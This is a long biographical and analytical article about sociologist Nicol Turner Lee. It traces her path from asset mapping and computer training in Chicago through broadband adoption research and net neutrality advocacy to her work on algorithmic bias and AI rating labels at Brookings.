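# Nicol Turner Lee: career in telecommunications and AI policy

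## Sociology at Northwestern and computer training in Chicago

Nicol Turner Lee is an American sociologist who works on internet access and, more recently, on fairness in artificial intelligence. According to her Brookings staff biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*, she is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and directs its Center for Technology Innovation (CTI). She was still there in November 2026, when she hosted *Who decides the future of AI?*, an episode of Brookings' TechTank podcast.

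Much of her career has focused on the digital divide, the gap between people who have and can use computers and the internet and those who lack them or cannot use them. Broadband availability is whether a company offers high-speed internet at a given address, and broadband adoption is whether the household subscribes to the service and uses it. New cables do not help families who cannot afford the service, so a street can have full availability but low adoption.

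Rosalind Smith, a 53-year-old security guard, was in that position. Williams-Harris (2008), in the Chicago Tribune report *For poor, a gaping digital divide*, wrote that Smith had lived for 15 years in West Woodlawn, on the city's South Side. High-speed service was available in the neighbourhood, and her daughter had given her a used computer two years earlier, but it sat unused. A connection would have added $20 to $33 or more to her monthly phone bill, and her rent, food and utilities were already going up. She told the paper she would have liked to pay bills online and send out résumés for a better job. Her home would count as served on a map of availability but as offline in a survey of adoption. Williams-Harris also cites Illinois figures from March 2008 in which 70 percent of households earning under $15,000 a year had no computer.

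### Education

Turner Lee earned a bachelor's degree in sociology and African American studies at Colgate University in 1990. She then went to Northwestern University, just north of Chicago, for a master's (1992) and a doctorate (2002) in sociology. These dates come from her curriculum vitae (Turner-Lee, 2016), which she wrote around the time she joined Brookings. She published as Nicol Turner until the early 2000s and then as Nicol Turner-Lee for some time. Brookings now omits the hyphen.

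Her dissertation was about the Black middle class and its fading collective memory of the civil rights movement, not computers. Her curriculum vitae gives the main title as *What Was the Deal with the Civil Rights Movement?* Northwestern University's list, *NU Sociology Dissertations* (2018), gives it as *How Would I Know About the Civil Rights Movement?*, with a subtitle that mentions assimilation as well as memory. She had given a conference paper called "What Was the Deal with the Civil Rights Movement" in 2001, so the first version may be a working title that stayed in her curriculum vitae. The university's version is probably safer to cite.

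### Mapping associations in Grand Boulevard

As a doctoral student, she also worked on a second line of research, closer to her later career. John McKnight and John Kretzmann directed Northwestern's Asset-Based Community Development Institute and had developed the idea behind it before she became involved. *Mapping Community Capacity* (McKnight and Kretzmann, 1990) set out to map a neighbourhood's assets.

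They were reacting against the usual way of planning for poor neighbourhoods, in which officials list a place's problems and then pay for services to fix them. "If you think about needs, all communities look the same," Kretzmann told Bardoe (2008), in *Assets Management*, a reprint of a magazine report from early 1996. In asset-based community development, organisers first find out what residents can do and which groups they have already formed, connect these with one another, and only then work out what to ask of outside institutions. Kretzmann argued that residents who had organised what they had would make better use of money from outside. He did not claim that neighbourhoods starved of investment could repair their own economies, though the approach could give governments an excuse to do less.

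In *Voluntary Associations in Low-Income Neighborhoods*, Kretzmann, McKnight and Turner looked for what Grand Boulevard, on Chicago's South Side, had besides poverty. About 36,000 people lived there, 99 percent of them African American, and the population had halved in twenty years. Median family income in 1989 was $8,371, compared with $30,707 for the city, and 82 percent of children lived below the poverty line.

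They also criticized recent studies that had reported Americans were joining fewer associations. Those studies relied on membership data from central sources, which miss groups that don't report their membership, such as prayer groups and weekly card games. So the team looked for groups directly. They defined an association as a face-to-face local group whose unpaid members do the essential work. This definition included churches with paid pastors but excluded social service agencies and businesses.

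They had tried the mapping out first in Rogers Park, a mixed neighbourhood on the North Side. In both places, as Kretzmann, McKnight and Turner, in *Building Community*, explain, residents and local organisations helped to design the surveys and carry them out. In Grand Boulevard the work went like this:

1. The researchers collected printed sources, including newspapers, newsletters, and the membership and contact lists of local institutions.
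2. They interviewed more than 45 community, religious and political leaders, who corrected the list and added to it.
3. They surveyed the neighbourhood block by block. This turned up more groups and gave them a working map of housing types and incomes.
4. With that map they telephoned 100 residents across four kinds of housing, from public high-rises to single-family homes, and asked which groups they belonged to.
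5. They took a random sample of 23 association leaders and asked what each group had done so far and what it would be willing to do.

The first four steps produced a list of 319 associations, about one for every 113 residents. The list included 71 congregations and 31 other religious groups, such as choirs and Bible classes. Forty-four groups advised or assisted schools, parks, public housing or the police. One of the smallest was a club of five women who walked down King Drive every day. Only seven associations were economic, six of them business groups and one concerned with employment.

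Kretzmann and colleagues report that 319 was far more than most residents or experts had expected. The figure only partly answers the research on decline. They counted once, in 1995, so it cannot show whether associational life in Grand Boulevard was growing or shrinking. They also don't report how many of the 319 a central register would have missed, which is the number they most needed for their argument.

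The interviews with leaders covered 28 possible activities. A selection of the answers, out of 23:

| Activity | Had already done it | Willing to do it | Not willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with youth | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| Working with senior citizens | 13 | 21 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood beautification | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Tackling youth truancy and gangs | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| Tackling domestic violence | 2 | 13 | 7 |
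| Helping local teenagers find jobs | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| Starting a job training programme | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Starting or attracting new businesses | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Getting banks to lend to local businesses | 1 | 19 | 2 |

The groups had plenty of experience in looking after people and almost none in jobs or business. Kretzmann and colleagues rely mostly on the "willing" column, which is the weaker evidence. With 23 respondents, each leader accounts for more than four percentage points, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that you would be happy to help. The interviewers pressed for examples of how a group might follow through, and the refusals over domestic violence suggest that leaders were not agreeing to everything out of politeness. Even so, Kretzmann and colleagues warn that nobody can measure intent, and that a group's capacity to act is very hard to judge.

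They also recommended that neighbourhoods pay for an organiser to bring the associations together, perhaps in a standing congress, and that funders make associations eligible for grants on the same terms as professional agencies. Bardoe found local leaders pleased with the results. Her example of the approach was the Grand Boulevard Federation, whose 22 residents and agency representatives were planning a project to help 50 families support themselves. But the inventory already listed the Federation, so the example mostly illustrates what the mapping found rather than its effects.

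It is unclear how much of the study was Turner Lee's own work. The title page lists Kretzmann and McKnight as co-directors, with "Nicol Turner, Research Associate" beneath them, and Bardoe, writing at the time, credits the survey to Kretzmann. Turner Lee's curriculum vitae lists her name first among the three and describes her as principal investigator and research fellow at the institute, in stints between 1996 and 2003.

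By the end of the decade she had done similar work in Savannah, Georgia; Benton Harbor, Michigan; and Austin, on Chicago's West Side. She was also the lead author of *A Guide to Mapping and Mobilizing the Associations in Local Neighborhoods* (Turner, McKnight and Kretzmann, 1999), a workbook based on the procedure. It shows readers how to collect and organise information on their own neighbourhood's associations, find out what each group does now, and ask what it might take on. The guide distinguishes associations, where unpaid members do the work, from institutions, where paid staff do it. The University of Kansas reprints the Grand Boulevard study as a worked example in Community Tool Box's *Needs Assessment Survey*, although the people who conducted the study wanted planners to stop starting from needs.

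### From associations to computers

The account of her move from block clubs to computers is mostly her own, given long afterwards. In Colgate University's *Innovator fixes her sights on the “digitally invisible”*, an alumni profile from 2021, she recalled tutoring children in a small computer lab in Chicago while she was a graduate student. She also helped adults from the South and West Sides apply for jobs online, and advised parents who were looking for work or public benefits. She said she realised then that technology "would soon become the new driver of inequality", presumably because people who cannot use a computer lose a way to get an income once employers and benefit offices take applications online.

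She recalled this some two decades later, without naming the lab or the year, in a profile that also announced her forthcoming book, *Digitally Invisible*. Her account fits the dated record reasonably well. She founded a computer training organisation in 1999. The next year she and Randal Pinkett, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, gave a paper in Seattle on an asset-based approach to community technology, and a version of it appeared as a book chapter in 2004.

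The two halves of that title conflict slightly. A divide is a deficit, and Kretzmann complained that planners saw only deficits in poor neighbourhoods. In her practical work in Chicago, Turner Lee seems to have accepted that the deficit was real while treating the people affected by it as potential teachers.

### The Neighborhood Technology Resource Center

Turner Lee founded the Neighborhood Technology Resource Center, a nonprofit that offered internet access and computer classes in places its students could easily reach, such as affordable housing, libraries, park buildings and churches. She chaired its board until 2009. The nonprofit ran one of the Neighborhood Networks, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) describes in *National Neighborhood Networks Week 2000* (2000) as partnerships that set up computer centres for people in public and assisted housing. HUD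 wanted the centres to teach computer skills and help residents move from welfare to work.

Nearly all the figures for the Center come from Turner Lee's own curriculum vitae. She reports four sites across the city with more than 300 workstations, serving more than 2,000 people a year. The largest project was funded by a $4 million grant from the Chicago Housing Authority, which had demolished public housing and was moving residents back into new mixed-income developments. Turner Lee led the effort to train those residents in basic and advanced computing. By her count, more than 1,000 took the training, and nearly 200 went on to living-wage jobs or computer certifications. That is fewer than one in five, and the share who found work may be lower because she counts jobs and certifications together. She gives no figure for similar residents who took no classes, so the effect of the training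 is unknown.

Williams-Harris reports that beginners at such training centres set up an e-mail account and learned tasks like downloading a file. They could then work towards certificates in Microsoft Office and other programs that employers ask for. One student, LaTashia Robinson, a 33-year-old single parent, had just started the introductory class at the Center's Bronzeville site, and a federal rental assistance programme paid her fees. She had grown up in the Dearborn Homes, a public housing project whose residents' management corporation appears in the Grand Boulevard inventory.

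Paula Marie, 54, had come to the Center about three years earlier, looking for work and tired of eating at soup kitchens. She did not know how to use a mouse. By 2008 she was an instructor there, teaching Housing Authority residents. Hers is only one case, and newspapers look for stories like it, but it illustrates the asset-based idea well. A needs survey would have recorded her as unemployed and computer-illiterate, yet she turned out to be able to teach.

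Turner Lee, whom the paper identified as the Center's founder, said that people with computer skills in India, China and African countries were advancing quickly in the global economy while Americans without those skills fell further behind. If people of colour continued to lag, she said, "they will never achieve full participation in society".

### One Economy

From 2003 she combined her work at the Center with an executive job at One Economy Corporation, a nonprofit that worked on the same problem on a much larger scale. NAMIC's *Dr. Nicol Turner-Lee Selected as President and CEO* (2012), a press release from a later employer in the cable industry, lists her last post at One Economy as senior vice president for external affairs, in charge of public relations, national partnerships and business development. In her curriculum vitae she uses that title for all six years and says she was responsible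 for a local budget of $5 million.

One Economy's strategy, as she describes it there, had three parts. The organisation helped to get broadband and computers into the homes of low-income people. It produced online information and media with a public purpose, so that new users would find something worth connecting for. It also employed young people as "Digital Connectors", who acted as go-betweens for the technology and their own communities. The first part would have helped Rosalind Smith, whose obstacle was the monthly charge. The other two were for people who needed more than a cheaper connection to get online, so One Economy worked largely on adoption.

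Turner Lee left both organisations in 2009, when she moved to Washington to run a new media and technology institute at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank focused on issues affecting Black Americans.

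## Broadband research and advocacy in Washington

Turner Lee held three posts in Washington before joining Brookings. From 2009 until early 2012 she was the first director of the Joint Center's Media and Technology Institute. She was then president of the National Association for Multi-ethnicity in Communications (NAMIC), a trade group that promotes diversity in the cable industry, until July 2013. In August 2013 she became vice president and chief research and policy officer of MMTC (now the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council), a civil rights group for the communications industries. In Washington she mostly argued about what the federal government should do for people like those she had taught to use computers in Chicago.

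### The 2010 adoption survey

The Joint Center launched the Institute around August 2008 to study how new communications technologies could improve life in minority communities. Jon Gant, Nicol Turner-Lee, Ying Li and Joseph Miller reported the Institute's first major research project, a telephone survey of 2,741 adults, in *National Minority Broadband Adoption* (2010). The survey came out in February 2010, while the FCC was finishing a National Broadband Plan that Congress had ordered the year before. Gant, the lead author, later became director of the federal Office of Minority Broadband Initiatives (James, 2024, *Celebrating Black History Month*).

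Princeton Survey Research Associates International conducted the telephone survey between 1 December 2009 and 4 January 2010, calling landlines and mobile phones and interviewing people in English or Spanish. It deliberately oversampled Black and Hispanic adults, interviewing more of them than their share of the population would call for. Black adults were about 11.5 percent of the population, so an ordinary sample of this size would have included around 315 of them. Dividing 315 people by income, age or schooling would have left some groups too small to draw conclusions about.

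To avoid this, the firm dialled more numbers in areas with many Black and Hispanic households. After the first 1,005 interviews, it also screened out white respondents. It finished with 1,023 Black, 834 Hispanic and 603 white respondents. It then weighted the answers so that each Black or Hispanic respondent counted for less in the national totals and each white respondent for more.

Uneven weights make the national totals less precise. The margin of error for a percentage p from n interviews is

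1.96 × √d × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where d, the design effect, measures how much precision the uneven weighting costs. For the full sample d was 3.46, which gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 790 people would have given. The margins were 4.4 points for Black respondents, 4.5 for Hispanic respondents and 5.0 for white respondents. Only about one in five eligible phone numbers led to a completed interview. Weighting can correct for the age or schooling of the people who refused, but not for everything else that might set them apart.

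Three quarters of all adults used the internet somewhere, at any speed, and 62 percent had broadband at home. The rates by group, in percent:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 79 | 69 | 59 |
| Has broadband at home | 65 | 57 | 47 |
| *Home broadband by family income* | | | |
| Under $20,000 | 39 | 45 | 31 |
| $20,000 to $50,000 | 56 | 65 | 64 |
| $50,000 or more | 84 | 79 | 82 |
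| *Home broadband by education* | | | |
| No high school diploma | 32 | 27 | 22 |
| High school diploma | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Some college | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| College degree | 80 | 83 | 85 |
| *Home broadband, aged 65 and over* | 33 | 15 | 17 |

The racial gap in broadband adoption disappeared among college graduates, and Black families earning under $50,000 were, if anything, more likely to have broadband than white families in the same income range. That could partly reflect age, since poor white households may include more retired people. Gant and colleagues concluded that age, income and education largely determine whether someone adopts broadband, regardless of race. But they examined each factor separately, so they could not say how much of the gap would remain between people of the same age, income and education. Among people over 65, white adults were still about twice as likely as Black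 or Hispanic adults to have broadband.

Interviewing in Spanish affected the results more than any other part of the design. Among Hispanic respondents, 66 percent of English speakers had broadband at home, about the same share as white respondents, compared with 21 percent of Spanish speakers. An English-only survey would have found hardly any gap between Hispanic and white respondents. Pew Research Center figures covering only English-speaking Hispanics had put them slightly ahead of white adults in 2009.

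Some of the claims in the summary are stronger than the data support. It describes well-off, college-educated and middle-aged members of minorities as the fastest-growing group of adopters, but a single survey cannot measure growth. In slides dated 24 March 2010, Gant, Turner-Lee and Li (2010) said they wanted to build a longitudinal database, which could have measured growth. The summary also says that nine out of ten low-income African Americans looked for jobs online. Interviewers asked that question only of internet users, who made up 56 percent of Black respondents in the lowest income band, so the true share is closer to half. That is still a lot of people, and it fits what Turner Lee had seen in Chicago.

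### Why people stayed offline

Gant and colleagues asked 881 people the main reason they did not use the internet at all. Forty-one percent said they weren't interested or had no need of it. Cost came next at 13 percent, then lack of access (12 percent) and difficulty (9 percent). White non-users mentioned cost somewhat more often than the others, and Hispanic non-users were the most likely to mention lack of access.

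These are reasons for staying off the internet, which can differ from reasons for not subscribing at home. Someone who used a library computer because she could not afford a connection counted as an internet user, so the interviewers did not ask her for a reason. The FCC's *Adoption and Utilization*, a chapter of the National Broadband Plan, reports a survey of people without broadband at home, whether or not they went online elsewhere. Thirty-six percent of them gave cost as the main reason, 22 percent a lack of digital skills or fear of what might happen online, and 19 percent a lack of anything worth paying for. Cost came first in this survey and lack of interest in the other, probably in large part because the interviewers asked different people a different question.

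Gant and colleagues also emphasized that 68 percent of non-users did not know of any company offering broadband in their neighbourhood, against 36 percent of users. They took this as a sign that people stayed offline because they believed they could not get a connection. However, only 3 percent of non-users said there was no provider. The rest of the gap may exist because people who don't want the internet have no reason to find out who sells it.

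Lack of interest could sometimes change. When the interviewers suggested specific uses, 52 percent of non-users said they would go online to keep in touch with friends and family. Among Black non-users, 45 percent said they would do so to find out about or apply for government benefits, and 44 percent to stay in touch with doctors. It is easy to say yes to a suggested use, so these figures are probably upper limits.

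To make sense of such answers, the team proposed studying "broadband acceptance" alongside adoption. They borrowed four factors from earlier research on why people take up new technology:

- whether people expect it to improve their lives
- how easy they expect it to be
- what the people around them do and think
- whether they have the equipment and help they need

Some evidence supported the third. Among 196 people who had been online for two years or less, 27 percent said a child, grandchild or other younger relative had done the most to get them started.

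The team called in fairly general terms for more support for libraries, schools and community centres in underserved areas, partnerships between government and business, and more research on mobile phones as a way to get online. It gave no formal list of recommendations.

In the same period, the Institute worked with five organisations of Black elected officials to produce the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies' report *Broadband Imperatives for African Americans*. The report recommended bringing broadband into homes and community institutions, pairing it with relevant content and training, and tying it to education, health care and employment. One of its case studies was an online channel run by One Economy, Turner Lee's previous employer. The report also put much more weight on price. In its analysis of Pew data, 53 percent of Black non-users said they would use broadband if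 the price came down, and another 14 percent if someone else paid.

### What the FCC used it for

The FCC published its broadband plan in March 2010. The adoption chapter cited the Joint Center survey twice on where people get online and who helps them. In one case, the FCC used it with its own survey to show that new users mostly rely on family and friends, or on people they trust, such as librarians and social service staff. Few of these helpers did this as their only job. The finding supported a proposal for a Digital Literacy Corps, whose members would teach computer skills in communities with low adoption. The FCC also cited a letter from One Economy for the wider digital literacy programme.

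The second citation was for library use. Among internet users in the survey, 51 percent of African Americans and 43 percent of Hispanics went online at a public library, compared with 27 percent of white users. The FCC wanted Congress to consider more money for libraries and community organisations, because eight in ten libraries had so few computers that they had waiting lists for at least part of the day.

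The FCC took its main adoption rates from its own survey of 5,005 adults, which found that 59 percent of African Americans and 49 percent of Hispanics had broadband at home. Each figure was two percentage points higher than the Joint Center's. The two surveys were separate and conducted a few months apart, so their close agreement is good evidence for both.

The Institute kept up its interest in the plan. Speed Matters' *The Joint Center Explores the Impact of the National Broadband Plan* describes a later forum on whether the FCC was carrying out the plan on time and whether it was helping underserved groups. The speakers included Blair Levin, the plan's main architect.

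### Sixteen months at NAMIC

Turner Lee left the Joint Center to run NAMIC on 2 April 2012. She took over from Kathy Johnson, who had resigned the previous September, according to Umstead's *NAMIC Names Nicol Turner-Lee New CEO*. She now managed an industry association instead of producing research.

Turner Lee stepped down from NAMIC on 31 July 2013. According to Cablefax's *Turner-Lee to Depart NAMIC*, she was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and the board gave no specific reason. The board had just completed an audit after an anonymous email alleged mismanagement there, and had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

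Her later biographies usually omit NAMIC. Turner-Lee (2015) mentioned the Joint Center and MMTC, but not the job in between, when she introduced herself to the Senate commerce committee in *Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action*. The omission may simply be because the job was short and produced no published research.

### A broadband agenda for people of colour

She returned to policy work at MMTC. In November 2013 she and David Honig published *Refocusing Broadband Policy*, which Turner-Lee later attached to her Senate testimony. They argued that fights over internet regulation were using up time and goodwill that should have gone into getting people online. They wrote that nearly half of African Americans and Hispanics were still unconnected.

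Honig and Turner Lee listed ten barriers, including low computer ownership, weak digital skills, cost, privacy worries, language, and a shortage of content made or owned by members of minorities. They linked cost to relevance, since people judge a price by what they expect to get for it. They had four proposals:

1. Modernise E-Rate, the federal programme that discounts internet connections for schools and libraries, and use broadband to improve teaching.
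2. Expand telemedicine and health services on mobile phones.
3. Create more digital jobs and business opportunities for people of colour.
4. Cut taxes on wireless service and online shopping that fall hardest on the poor.

They wanted government to "collaborate first" with companies and community groups before regulating. This programme for broadband adoption follows fairly directly from the 2010 survey, though the survey contained little about taxes or minority-owned businesses. The programme also put MMTC on one side of the net neutrality debate.

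### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing websites or charging their owners for faster delivery. By 2014 nearly everyone in the debate said they wanted an open internet, but they disagreed about which law the FCC should use to protect it.

One possible legal basis for net neutrality rules was Title II of the Communications Act, which Congress wrote for telephone companies. It treats them as common carriers, which must serve all customers on reasonable terms, and lets the FCC control their prices. The other was Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tells the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's earlier net neutrality rules. The court agreed that Section 706 gave the FCC some power over broadband companies,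 but ruled that the agency could not impose common carrier duties on them because it had chosen not to classify them as common carriers.

President Obama then urged the FCC to use Title II. MMTC and a coalition of 45 other organisations had already asked the FCC to stay with Section 706, and Turner Lee made their case to the Senate committee on 21 January 2015. The NAACP, the National Urban League and the League of United Latin American Citizens also supported Section 706.

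Turner-Lee did not ask for an unregulated internet. She wanted the FCC to bring back its ban on blocking and to presume that paid fast lanes were unlawful unless a company could show that one helped consumers, as a telemedicine service might. Customers would also get a quick complaint procedure modelled on employment discrimination law, so that they could get a ruling without hiring a lawyer. Her objections to Title II were mainly economic:

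- Congress had designed it for a telephone monopoly, and she did not think broadband was one.
- Price controls and new charges would discourage companies from building networks. They would cut back first where few people subscribed, which often meant poor and minority neighbourhoods.
- The FCC could promise not to apply the harshest parts of Title II, but it would take years of rulemaking and lawsuits to settle which parts those were. Investors would hold back in the meantime.

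The investment argument is plausible, but her evidence for it was thin. She cited economists who expected regulation to reduce investment and raise prices for people on the edge of subscribing. None of this evidence measured Title II's effect on broadband in minority neighbourhoods, because the FCC had not yet tried it. The argument also fits poorly with another study she cited, in which about two thirds of households without broadband said they would not subscribe at any price. If that is right, a modest price rise would not affect most of the people she was worried about, although it could still hurt the remaining third and families already struggling to pay.

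The court had thrown out the ban on blocking because it amounted to a common carrier duty. A new ban under Section 706 would have had to leave companies some room to bargain, making it weaker than one under Title II. Turner Lee asked Congress to write the ban into law, which would have solved this problem.

Other civil rights groups, including Color of Change, supported Title II. They feared that a network owner able to favour some traffic would favour whoever could pay, at the expense of Black activists and small publishers who could reach an audience online without anyone's permission. MMTC and these groups wanted to protect many of the same people, but MMTC focused more on those who had no connection yet, while Color of Change focused more on what people could do once they were connected.

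The FCC classified broadband under Title II in February 2015 but promised not to regulate prices. It dropped the classification in 2017 and restored it in 2024. In January 2025, an appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to classify broadband this way. Congress never passed the law Turner Lee had asked for.

### The dispute over industry money

MMTC and several other groups that opposed Title II accepted money from telephone and cable companies, which also opposed it. Critics said the money had shaped the groups' positions. The groups denied this and said they were acting on the needs of the people they represented.

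Companies also give to groups that already agree with them, so MMTC's agreement with its donors does not show whether their money influenced its positions. Some of its proposals would have been unwelcome to them. MMTC asked Congress to protect the FCC's consumer powers and let the agency ban digital redlining, in which a company refuses to build in poorer areas on the same terms as in richer ones. On Title II, the issue that mattered most to the companies, MMTC sided with them.

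The criticism concerned the organisations' funding and is not evidence of why Turner Lee held her views. She had been working on broadband adoption since her training centres in Chicago, well before she joined MMTC. The 2010 survey, which did not discuss net neutrality, had already led her and her co-authors to consider factors other than the supply of cables.

### Lifeline and data discrimination

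A 2016 paper she wrote at MMTC dealt with the cost of running Lifeline, the federal subsidy for poor households' phone and internet service. The FCC had recommended in its 2010 plan that Lifeline cover broadband as well as telephones. Many eligible households were not using the subsidy. In 2008, only five states had an estimated participation rate above 50 percent.

The other paper, from 2015, was about data discrimination, in which companies use personal data in ways that disadvantage some groups. It is the earliest sign found so far of her interest in what happens to people after they get online, an interest that became her work on algorithmic bias at Brookings.

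## From internet access to algorithmic bias at Brookings

Turner Lee moved from MMTC to Brookings in about 2016. In *Center for Technology Innovation welcomes Dr. Nicol Turner-Lee*, Darrell West, who ran the Governance Studies programme and CTI, announced her appointment as a fellow. She was to study policies for more equitable access to technology, much as she had at MMTC, and the announcement does not mention algorithms.

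At an event in January 2020, she still introduced herself as a fellow and called West her boss, according to the transcript (Brookings, 2020). That June she became director of CTI, the post West had held when she arrived. The Benton Institute reported the appointment on 25 June in *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director* (2020). She was a senior fellow by October 2022, and the promotion probably came with the directorship.

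CTI publishes research on technology policy and holds public events. Turner Lee is also co-editor-in-chief of its TechTank blog and podcast. According to Brookings' *Can AI developers be incentivized to debias their algorithms?*, the podcast came out every two weeks, and she and West moderated it either in turn or together.

### The 2019 paper on algorithmic bias

Turner Lee's publications had shifted to algorithmic bias before she became director. In *Detecting racial bias in algorithms and machine learning*, Turner Lee (2018) argued that automated decisions were harming racial groups, and called for a more diverse technology workforce and public policies to detect the bias. The article is a commentary on other people's research. In 2019 she and West started a Brookings series on AI governance and bias.

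Her fullest treatment of the subject is *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, which she wrote with Paul Resnick, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton of the Better Business Bureau. They drew on two roundtables with 40 participants from universities, companies and civil society groups. Brookings published the paper on 22 May 2019, the day of a CTI event where the mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke (Brookings, 2019).

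They define algorithmic bias as outcomes that are systematically worse for one group of people when no relevant difference between the groups justifies it. Nobody has to intend it. They concentrate on two causes:

- **Past human prejudice.** Amazon trained a recruiting program on ten years of résumés, mostly from white men. The program learned to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's", and Amazon dropped it.
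- **Unrepresentative data.** A program makes more mistakes about people who rarely appear in the examples it learned from. Too many examples can also do harm. Black Americans are over-represented in police mugshot databases, which gives a face-matching program more chances to match them wrongly.

Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, because other facts can stand in for it. Amazon chose areas for same-day delivery by their number of Prime members, their distance from a warehouse and the supply of drivers, which excluded poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. This closely resembles the digital redlining that MMTC had complained of in broadband, although the exclusion did not have to be deliberate.

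The paper's clearest numbers come from Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were right about white men 99 percent of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was more than 20 percent in one program and 34 percent in the other two. Turner Lee and her co-authors also give an "overall" error rate of under 1 percent, which looks like a slip and is almost certainly the rate for lighter-skinned men. A program that is wrong about 34 percent of darker-skinned women can have an overall error rate below 1 percent only if those women make up less than 3 percent of the photographs, and Buolamwini had chosen a varied set of faces.

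A realistic average would still hide most of the problem. Suppose darker-skinned women are a fifth of the people in the photographs, and the program is wrong about 34 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The overall error rate is then 0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 1, or 7.6 percent. A buyer who saw only "92 percent accurate" would not know that nearly all the mistakes involved darker-skinned women.

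### When two tests of fairness disagree

More accurate data would help with faces, but it would not settle the argument over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some US judges use these scores when they decide on bail. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants were more likely to get a high score than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate.

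Both can be true, as the Brookings paper points out without showing the arithmetic. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and in both groups 60 percent of those with a high score and 20 percent of those with a low score reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 | 300 |
| High score, and reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| Low score | 400 | 700 |
| Low score, and reoffend | 80 | 140 |
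| Do not reoffend | 560 | 680 |
| Do not reoffend, but had a high score | 240 (43%) | 120 (18%) |

The score is fair by Northpointe's test, since a high score means the same thing in both groups. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in Group B. The overall reoffending rates are 44 percent in Group A and 32 percent in Group B. As long as those rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no score can mean the same thing in both groups and also produce equal rates of false alarms and misses.

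The definition of bias does not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a relevant difference. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the measured gap in reoffending comes from bias. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton conclude that fairness is a human decision and that society needs principles for choosing which errors to equalise. They don't propose any, so the paper doesn't show developers how to make that choice.

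### The bias impact statement

Their main practical proposal is a bias impact statement, a set of questions that developers answer while they design a system and before they release it. There are five main questions, each with more detailed ones under it:

1. What will the automated decision do? Developers say whom it will affect most, and whether the training data are diverse and reliable enough.
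2. How will they detect bias? They say when and on whom they will test the system, and how much bias they will accept before correcting it.
3. What are their incentives? They say what they stand to gain, how open they will be about the design, and what they will do if they foresee a bad outcome.
4. How will they involve other people, such as users and civil society groups?
5. Have they considered diversity, both in the design team and in the places where people will use the system?

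A team that answered these questions honestly would catch some problems early, but the company asks them of itself and doesn't have to show the answers to anyone outside. New York University's AI Now Institute had proposed a stronger process for government agencies, with outside review, notice to the people affected and public comment. Turner Lee and her co-authors thought that approach paid too little attention to planning before the decision and oversight of the system.

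They also recommended regular audits, preferably by outsiders. Their best example supports outside audits more than self-questioning. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to score children's risk of removal from their homes. In 2017, independent evaluators found that white children with the highest risk scores were less likely to be removed than Black children with similar scores. The county considered this finding when it rebuilt the program, and introduced the new version in November 2018.

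Beyond voluntary measures, the paper calls on Congress to clarify how civil rights laws apply online. It also recommends "safe harbors", which would let companies collect sensitive data such as race to test for bias, and "regulatory sandboxes", where they could try out products under lighter rules. This preference for working with companies before regulating them was also part of her broadband agenda at MMTC.

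Industry money also raises a question about the paper. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave Brookings general, unrestricted support, and Resnick was a consultant to Facebook. Eight people at the roundtables came from Facebook, Google or Microsoft. On the other hand, the paper discloses the funding and Resnick's consulting, and its examples of bias include products from Amazon and Facebook.

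### A rating label for algorithms

The 2019 paper had suggested some public recognition for companies that took care to avoid bias. Turner Lee turned this into a fuller proposal in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022). She modeled it on Energy Star, the voluntary US label for appliances that meet federal guidelines on energy efficiency.

Under her proposal, companies, government agencies and consumer groups would first agree on standards for a fair system. A system that met them would carry a visible label. People subject to its decisions would then report how it had treated them, and the developers would use those reports to improve it. She wanted this last step because a program can work in the laboratory and still discriminate in use. The label was meant for decisions with serious consequences, in areas like lending, employment, education and health care, not for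 film recommendations.

Turner Lee did not think a rating label could replace regulation. In TechTarget's *AI systems need Energy Star-like rating, says policy expert*, she said policymakers should set "guardrails" for the riskiest uses, and the developer or the company licensing the system should test and audit it.

John Breyault of the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, told Turner Lee at a webinar in October 2022 that companies often set up voluntary schemes to avoid stricter regulation and then game them, according to Brookings' *How Incentive-Based Rating Systems Can Mitigate Online Biases* (2022). He thought Energy Star was better than most because the government agencies involved could step in if companies abused it. However, a defendant cannot choose a judge who doesn't use the algorithm the way a shopper can choose a different refrigerator.

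Breyault preferred the approach of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies that electrical goods are safe. Building codes and insurers often require its mark, so nobody has to look for it before plugging in a coffee maker. He wanted high-risk AI to meet a similar baseline, with optional ratings left for less serious uses.

Turner Lee conceded that self-regulation "has its good and its bad" and suggested combining the two models. She defended her own by saying that it gave ordinary people a part in finding what the developers had missed, and asked whether the alternative was to give up on consumers having any role. "The bottom line is we need something," she said at the end. This is a fair reply to someone who would do nothing, but Breyault had offered a stricter alternative, and she had no real answer to his point about people who cannot opt out.

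Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence pointed out that the government did not have enough trained people to certify anything. Turner Lee answered that sociologists, philosophers and lawyers could do part of the work, since many of the failures were social and not technical. Wald liked the idea but said these experts would still need training in the technology.

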